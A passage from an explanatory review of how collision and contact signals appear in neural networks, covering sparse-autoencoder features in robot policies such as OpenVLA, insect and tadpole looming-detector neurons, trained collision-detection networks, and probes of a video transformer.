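Suppose an activity vector has two coordinates and there are three available features: $(1, 0)$ for "gripper closing", $(0, 1)$ for "pot nearby" and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for "touching the pot". The vector $(1.2, 1.6)$ is exactly twice the third feature, with a total activation of 2. It is also exactly 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second, with a total of 2.8. The penalty is lower for the smaller total, so the autoencoder uses the "touching the pot" feature. Neither coordinate alone would identify touch, since each is also high in other situations. For OpenVLA, the researchers learned 16,384 features, of which about 50 were active at a time.

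The autoencoder doesn't name its features, so Ahmed and colleagues tested each one against a fixed list of labels. They accepted a label only if it was true at least 90% of the time that the feature was active, and if the feature was active in at least 5% of the cases where the label was true. They then repeated the test on new episodes. The rule is strict about selectivity but lenient about sufficiency, since a feature could be labeled "touching the pot" and still be inactive during 95% of touches.

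On OpenVLA, features received names under this rule, but individual neurons, random directions and the features of an untrained copy of the model did not. These names therefore depend on training, unlike Luo and colleagues' cell types. Single units did better in another policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, where raw coordinates matched 13 to 16 labels per task, compared with 42 to 53 for the autoencoder's features. On a physical robot that ran $\pi_{0.5}$, linear probes could decode every label on the list, including many that no single coordinate matched, so the information can be present even when no individual neuron can be named for it.

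The labels cover the robot's movements, the stage of the task and whether an object is touched, grasped, lifted or carried. For a third policy, LingBot-VLA, they include each arm's contact with the pot or bell it is supposed to handle. None of the labels marks an unwanted collision. The blind agent's contact signal marks a move that went wrong, so even a reliable feature for intended contact would be a different kind of finding.

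Ahmed and colleagues tested whether the policy acts through features for upcoming movements, such as "arm going down next", by fixing each feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while the robot was working. In OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92% for 12 of 14 such labels. Fixing other features in the same way had almost no effect.

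In $\pi_{0.5}$ the same test moved the arm along the correct axis but in the opposite direction. Activating the feature for movement towards +x cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues traced the reversal to the way the policy encodes its decisions, and found that supervised probes also pointed in the opposite direction. A feature or unit that is reliably active after collisions could likewise have the opposite effect on behaviour from the one its name suggests.

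Researchers disagree about how general such features are. Ahmed and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues (2026), who also studied OpenVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, judged most of their features to be memorised, meaning active only in a narrow set of episodes or scenes. At most one in ten was general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in two hundred. Swann and colleagues had averaged each layer's activity over the whole image and instruction before training the autoencoder. Ahmed and colleagues kept every position separate and attribute the low figure partly to the averaging. The names they gave their own features remained accurate on a held-out task. A collision feature would have to pass the same kind of test, because it might otherwise respond only to one memorised piece of furniture.

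*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) starts from events in a robot's behaviour and looks for features that accompany them. Rogers, Lin and Brown summarise that work in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), but they start from the outcome. They recorded 500 attempts by OpenVLA at household tasks, about half of them successful, and looked for features whose strongest activations came almost entirely from successes or almost entirely from failures.

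Their feature 480 is the closest to a collision signal in this group of studies. Of the 30 attempts in which it was most active, 29 failed. Its activity rose sharply and then stayed high while the robot remained almost motionless near its target. In the clearest cases, the gripper reached a moka pot and stayed in contact with it but never moved it to the stove. The feature's automatically written description is of an arm that moves right towards the pot's handle but isn't holding the pot. This description predicted the feature's activity on new clips with an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for shuffled descriptions.

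OpenVLA works from the current image and has no record of the previous one, so it can't tell whether the gripper has moved. The feature must therefore be responding to how the scene looks, even though the pattern would fit a feature for being stuck. The way Rogers and colleagues ranked attempts may explain the link with failure. They scored each attempt by the feature's highest average over any 40 consecutive steps. If a feature were 1 whenever the gripper was beside the pot and 0 otherwise, a robot that picked the pot up after 10 steps there would score 0.25, and one that stalled there for 40 steps would score 1. Stalled attempts would then score highest even if the feature registered only that the gripper was close to the pot. To find out whether it registers contact, the researchers could compare stalls in which the gripper touches the pot with stalls in which it stops just short.

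## Networks trained to detect collisions, and the animal neurons they resemble

The blind agent's network was trained without collision labels. Other networks learn from data in which every collision is labeled, and some animals have evolved neurons that detect approaching objects. These cases show what a clear collision detector looks like and how a small network can learn one, but they don't show that a reward for navigation alone would produce one. Most of them also use vision and respond before contact, whereas the blind agent has to infer a collision afterwards from its position.

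### Looming

The image of an approaching object grows slowly at first and then very fast, a pattern that biologists call looming. Suppose a ball of radius $R$ moves straight towards an eye at speed $v$, and its centre is at distance $D$. Its angular size, the angle it fills in the field of view, is

$$\theta = 2\arcsin\frac{R}{D}$$

and that angle grows at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \frac{2Rv}{D\sqrt{D^2-R^2}}$$

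For a ball with a radius of 10 centimetres that approaches at 1 metre per second, this gives:

| Distance to centre | Time until contact | Angular size | Rate of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.9 s | 5.7° | 2.9° per second |
| 1 m | 0.9 s | 11.5° | 11.5° per second |
| 0.5 m | 0.4 s | 23.1° | 46.8° per second |
| 0.2 m | 0.1 s | 60° | 331° per second |

In the first second, the ball covers a metre and its image grows by less than 6°. The image then grows by 37° in the 0.3 seconds between the last two rows.

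The timing depends only on the ratio $R/v$, here 0.1 seconds, so a ball ten times as large and ten times as fast produces the same images at the same times before contact. An object fills 60° when its centre is $2R$ away. Its surface is then $R$ away, so contact follows after $R/v$. A neuron whose activity peaks at 60° therefore peaks 0.1 seconds before contact with this ball, and 0.05 seconds before contact with a ball twice as fast. If a neuron's peak times before contact fall on a straight line when plotted against $R/v$, the neuron probably tracks angular size.

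Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shallow neural networks trained to detect collisions* that an approaching object looks larger even if it will pass to one side, so growth alone doesn't mean a collision is coming. When an object is on a collision course, its edges spread outwards in every direction, whereas opposite edges of an object that will miss can move the same way across the eye. A good detector must also not respond when an object moves away or when the whole scene shifts as the animal turns.

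A looming signal indicates that a collision will follow if the current movement continues. It is similar to an obstacle-ahead signal, but the two can differ. When an agent stands still in front of a wall, for example, the wall blocks its way but nothing in its view expands.

### The locust's LGMD and the fruit fly's LPLC2

Locusts have two large neurons that respond to looming objects, the lobula giant movement detectors LGMD-1 and LGMD-2. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2021) describe their selectivity in *Robustness of Bio-Inspired Visual Systems for Collision Prediction in Critical Robot Traffic*. Both neurons fire faster as an object approaches, until it reaches a certain angular size. They respond only briefly to an object that crosses the view at constant speed, and inhibition silences them when the brightness of the whole scene changes. LGMD-1 responds to both light and dark objects, while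 LGMD-2 responds only to objects darker than their background.

Each LGMD spike triggers a spike in a second neuron, which prepares the hind legs for an escape jump, according to *Visual motion sensitivity in descending neurons in the hoverfly*. The process takes less than 50 milliseconds from image to movement.

Fu and colleagues used a model of both LGMDs as the only collision sensor on small wheeled robots, which braked when the model signaled an impending collision. The model multiplies the two neurons' spike counts. If a dark object moves away and LGMD-1 fires three times while LGMD-2 stays silent, the product is zero and the robot keeps driving. Because the researchers designed the model by hand, its success shows that the computation is useful, but not that a network would learn it in training.

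The fruit fly divides collision detection among more than 200 LPLC2 cells, each of which covers a cone of about 60°. An LPLC2 cell has branches in four layers of the fly's visual system, and each layer carries signals about motion in one direction: up, down, left or right. The branch that receives rightward motion covers the right side of the cell's field, the branch for upward motion covers the top, and so on. Edges that spread out from the centre therefore excite all four branches, while inward motion inhibits the cell. LPLC2 cells don't respond to a shrinking dark disc, to darkening without movement, or to a pattern that sweeps across the whole field.

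LPLC2 cells excite the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers the fly's jump and take-off. Flies jump at once when experimenters activate these cells with light, and jump less often at looming objects when the cells' output is blocked, which is evidence that the cells drive escape. *Optic flow based spatial vision in insects* describes an experiment that switched off neurons one stage earlier in the pathway, the motion detectors that respond to small patches of the scene. Tethered flies then no longer took evasive action or extended their legs to land when an object loomed.

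Other fly neurons with similar selectivity can have different roles. *Visual projection neurons in the Drosophila lobula link feature detection* compares two cell types, LC6 and LC16, that both respond to dark looming discs and prefer similar speeds. Activating LC6 makes a fly jump, while activating LC16 makes it walk backwards. Recordings of their responses to looming would not reveal this difference. The effect of activating a neuron can also depend on what the animal is doing. The hoverfly paper cites two types of looming-sensitive neuron that cause take-off when experimenters activate them in a standing fly but a landing response in a flying one. An artificial collision unit might likewise make an agent turn left in one place and right in another, so averaging over all situations could hide its effect.

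Anatomy may help explain why single cell types are so easy to label in the fly. *Visual processing in the fly, from photoreceptors to behavior* describes how cells such as LC6 and LPLC2 compress detailed maps of the visual scene into a few tens of channels on the way to the central brain. The blind agent's memory has no comparable bottleneck, so its network has less need to give a signal its own channel.

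### A small network trained to tell hits from misses

Zhou and colleagues asked whether the task of detecting collisions could explain the shape of an LPLC2 cell. They built a network with the fly's basic layout, trained it to recognise collisions, and compared the result with recordings from real cells.

Each unit in the network covers a 60° cone and receives four maps of motion, one per direction, at a spacing of 5°. If $x_{m,k}$ is the map of motion in direction $k$ across the field of unit $m$, the unit's activity and the network's output are

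$$r_m = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k \cdot x_{m,k} + b_r\Big), \qquad p(\text{hit}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{M} r_m + b\Big)$$

The weights $w_k$ determine where motion in the field excites the unit and where it inhibits it. All $M$ units share the same weights and differ only in where they point. The researchers made the four sets of weights rotated copies of one another and required each to be symmetrical, which left 56 weights and two constants to learn. The network has no memory, but the motion maps are already computed by comparing successive moments.

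The data consisted of 5,200 simulated scenes. In a quarter of them, a ball flew straight at the fly. In an eighth the ball came close but missed, in another eighth it moved away, and in the remaining half cluttered surroundings rotated around the fly. The label was 1 for a hit and 0 for everything else. Training adjusted the weights so that $p(\text{hit})$ matched the label. Training used no data from neurons, and the network did not control a simulated body.

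The researchers trained networks of ten sizes, from 1 to 256 units, using 200 random starting points for each size. Some runs failed and ended with weights near zero. The successful runs fell into two groups with nearly opposite weights. In "outward" solutions, motion away from the centre of the field excites a unit, as in a real LPLC2 cell. In "inward" solutions, motion towards the centre excites it, which seems counterintuitive for detecting an approaching object.

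The inward design works because most objects don't approach along the centre of a given unit's field. If balls arrive equally often from every direction, only 6.7% come from within 30° of the unit's axis, while 43.3% come from between 30° and 90°. The image of a ball approaching from the side expands from the edge of the unit's field towards the centre. A single inward unit responds to these approaches, so it detects more collisions than a single outward unit, which responds to the rarer head-on ones.

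The inward design's advantage shrinks as the number of units grows. With 256 overlapping fields, every approaching ball is near the centre of some unit's field, so the outward units miss very little. Above 32 units, both designs had an AUC close to 1. Outward networks were better at rejecting misses and retreating balls, and inward networks were better at rejecting rotation. When the researchers made the task harder by adding a rotating background to half of the scenes with a moving ball, the outward design did better overall.

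The number of units had a surprisingly small effect on how often each design appeared, at least in the basic network. It mattered much more in a second version, in which inhibitory signals pass through a cut-off of their own before they reach the unit:

| Network | Units | Outward runs | Inward runs | Outward share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 | 45 | 142 | 24% |
| Basic | 256 | 49 | 119 | 29% |
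| Separate cut-off for inhibition | 1 | 44 | 39 | 53% |
| Separate cut-off for inhibition | 256 | 64 | 10 | 86% |

A third version replaced the function that cuts off negative activity with a smoother one. It produced only inward solutions when it had fewer than 32 units. So the same task and labels can lead to opposite detectors, and small details of the network influence which one develops.

The outward solution from the basic network with 256 units closely matched recordings from LPLC2 cells. It responded strongly to an expanding disc and weakly to other kinds of motion, and movement at the edge of its field suppressed it, as in the fly. It also tracked angular size, and its peak time varied linearly with $R/v$, although its inputs contain only motion. Zhou and colleagues give two likely reasons. Size and speed of expansion rise together as an object approaches, and a larger image has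 a longer edge, which activates more motion detectors.

The match is impressive because the researchers never fitted the network to neural data, but the training task doesn't guarantee it. The inward solutions perform the task without resembling LPLC2, as do some of the second version's outward solutions, which respond to moving stripes or lack the suppression at the edge of the field. Much of the solution was also set in advance from the fly's anatomy, including the four directions of motion and the 60° field.

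By the standards used for the blind agent, an outward unit is an unusually well-understood detector. Researchers know how it responds to each kind of scene, and its effect on the output follows from the equation because the network adds up the units' responses. Detecting collisions from all directions takes the whole population of units, since a single unit can't cover them all.

### Looming without a label in the tadpole

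*Emergence of Selectivity to Looming Stimuli in a Spiking Network Model* (Jang, Ramirez-Vizcarrondo and colleagues, 2016) models the tadpole's optic tectum, the brain area that processes most of the animal's visual input. The model responds selectively to looming without any training, collision label or learning rule. The selectivity emerges from how the neurons behave and connect.

The tadpole model has 400 neurons in a 20 × 20 grid, which excite one another and receive input from a matching grid of retinal cells. The neurons were tuned to match recordings from real tadpoles, whose cells fire a few spikes and then fall silent even if strong input continues. A sudden dark flash activates the whole grid at once, so every neuron fires briefly and stops. An expanding dark disc reaches the neurons ring by ring. Those already firing excite the ones the edge is about to reach, and the disc produces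 more spikes in total than the flash.

This preference for looming appeared with three different patterns of connections, as long as the retinal input and the connections within the grid were both strong enough. But when Jang and colleagues made the neurons also fire at random, a narrower range of connection strengths produced the preference, and at high noise levels none did.

Experiments on live tadpoles also supported one of the model's predictions. Prolonged visual stimulation changes the neurons' properties, and a model adjusted to reflect these changes lost its preference for slow looming but largely kept its preference for fast looming. Tadpoles given the same stimulation avoided slow black circles less often, and their average avoidance score fell from 0.73 to 0.51. An earlier experiment had found no such decline in avoidance of smaller, faster circles.

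Real tadpoles use inhibition, which this model lacks. Brown University (2014) reported an experiment in which researchers either blocked or strengthened inhibition in the tectum. After either change, the tectum's output was no longer selective for approaching objects. Blocking inhibition also made individual cells lose their selectivity. When inhibition was strengthened, the cells stayed selective but could no longer pass on a collective signal.

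Khakhalin, who also worked on the 2016 model, describes a 2019 study in which a network of this kind learned to respond selectively to looming objects through exposure to realistic visual stimuli. Its main learning rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a connection when the first neuron fires shortly before the second and weakens it when the order is reversed. An expanding edge activates neurons in a regular order, so the rule links them into chains that later respond best to that order. Two other processes adjusted how easily each neuron fired and made connections compete.

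This case comes closest to a collision signal that nobody specified, because the network had neither a label nor ready-made chains. But the network is selective for a visual pattern, which a blind agent does not receive, and it would develop that selectivity even if the approaching objects never hit anything.

### A navigation agent with a separate collision predictor

Engineers can help an agent anticipate collisions by training a collision predictor directly and giving its output to the policy. *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Lian and Zhang, 2025) does this for ObjectGoal agents in AI2-THOR, the simulator in which iSEE's probes had found little information about contact.

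Their predictor is an LSTM with two layers of 512 units, designed to signal an obstacle ahead. At each step, it receives the camera image and the previous action and outputs the probability that a forward move would end in a collision. It is trained only on steps where the agent moves forward, with the correct answers supplied by the simulator, so it can't succeed by learning that collisions follow forward moves and not turns.

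Training has two stages. For the first million episodes, the agent explores without a penalty for collisions. The predictor learns from these collisions, but the policy receives a zero in place of the predictor's output. For the next two million episodes, the predictor stays frozen, the policy receives its output, and each collision subtracts 0.5 from the reward.

They measured how often agents reached the target without a single collision. This was the result in new rooms for one existing agent, L-sTDE, trained in five ways:

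| Training | Collision-free success |
|---|---|
| Original method | 60.0% |
| Collision penalty from the start | 61.2% |
| Predictor throughout, no penalty | 60.2% |
| Penalty in the second stage, no predictor | 63.3% |
| Penalty in the second stage, with predictor | 65.3% |

The staged penalty accounts for 3.3 of the 5.3 points gained, and the predictor for the other 2. This suggests that even an agent with a camera and a penalty for collisions doesn't learn everything useful about obstacles from reward alone. But the predictor also adds two LSTM layers, so part of its 2-point gain could come from the larger network. Testing a version with the same extra layers but no collision labels would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of network size.

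The version with a predictor but no penalty generalised poorly. Its collision-free success exceeded 80% in the training rooms but was barely above the original agent's in new ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy came to rely on predictions that were almost perfect in the training rooms and less accurate elsewhere.

The difference was much larger on a physical robot. Another agent, TDANet, completed none of 15 runs without a collision under its original training, 4 with the staged penalty, and 12 with the full method. But in these trials the robot sensed obstacles with a laser scanner, because real camera images differ from simulated ones. The 12 successes therefore show that a policy can make good use of a reliable collision signal, but not that the predictor trained on simulated images would have supplied one.

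The swap test proposed for the blind agent's ten units would be easy here because the signal is one number. The experimenter would just set that number to 1 in an open corridor and to 0 in front of a table. Comparing agents trained with and without a predictor is less direct, since their policies also differ in other things they learned.

### Looming inside a video transformer

When the label applies only to a network's final output, signals related to collisions can appear at several stages inside it. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (Zhou, 2026) examines this in VideoMAEv2, a transformer with 86 million parameters that had learned to fill in hidden parts of videos. Zhou trained it further to predict collisions from dashcam clips that end 0.5 to 1.5 seconds before the event. The dataset counts near-collisions as positive cases along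 with real ones, so a positive label indicates danger more than contact.

Zhou averaged each layer's activity over the whole clip and fitted linear probes to the resulting 768 numbers. The target for looming was the outward motion in the centre of the picture minus the outward motion at its edges. The subtraction removes the expansion that the car's own forward movement causes. A clip counted as "approach" if the result was positive and as "retreat" otherwise.

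| Probe target | First layer tested (0) | Layer 4 | Last layer (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looming, $R^2$ | – | 0.623 | 0.489 |
| Approach or retreat, AUC | – | 0.881 | 0.837 |
| Collision label, AUC | 0.691 | – | 0.815 |

Here $R^2$ is the share of the variation in looming that the probe explains. Both motion signals were easiest to read at layer 4, and the collision label at the last layer. This may be because the network first computes how things are moving and then combines this with other clues, such as the type of road or the position of other cars. The probes can't confirm that order, or separate what the collision labels added from what the network had already learned by filling in missing parts of videos.

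Zhou went on to remove units, though not to look for collision neurons. Each of the 12 layers has 3,072 units in its feed-forward part, the same number as the blind agent's whole memory. Zhou ranked them by their estimated effect on the collision output and set the lowest-ranked to zero:

| Share of units kept | AUC, highest-ranked units | AUC, random units |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.793 | 0.793 |
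| 80% | 0.785 | 0.751 |
| 50% | 0.753 | 0.529 |
| 30% | 0.641 | 0.478 |
| 20% | 0.416 | 0.425 |

It matters which units remain, since removing a random half reduces the network almost to guessing. But the prediction also depends on a great many units, and even the best-ranked fifth, about 600 per layer, was not enough. Ten units were enough in the blind agent, partly because the test was different. Wijmans and colleagues read those ten units with a probe and left the network intact, while Zhou tested whether the network still worked after units were removed.

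With half the units removed, balanced accuracy at the original decision threshold fell from 0.712 to 0.575, close to the chance level of 0.5. Much of the drop came from the remaining units producing smaller output values. With a new threshold, chosen on separate data, balanced accuracy was 0.677. An ablation that mainly changes the scale of a collision signal can therefore seem to destroy it if the threshold stays the same.

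Another experiment casts some doubt on whether the network depends on the looming signal that the probes found. Zhou compared six ways of shortening the computation by discarding or merging parts of the video. How well a method preserved the probes' accuracy correlated only weakly (0.22) with how well it preserved collision prediction in difficult scenes with a lot of harmless motion. Six methods are too few to be conclusive, and the probes' accuracy was averaged over other targets as well as looming. Removing the looming direction itself, as Hilton and colleagues did with saws in CoinRun, would test directly whether the network depends on it.
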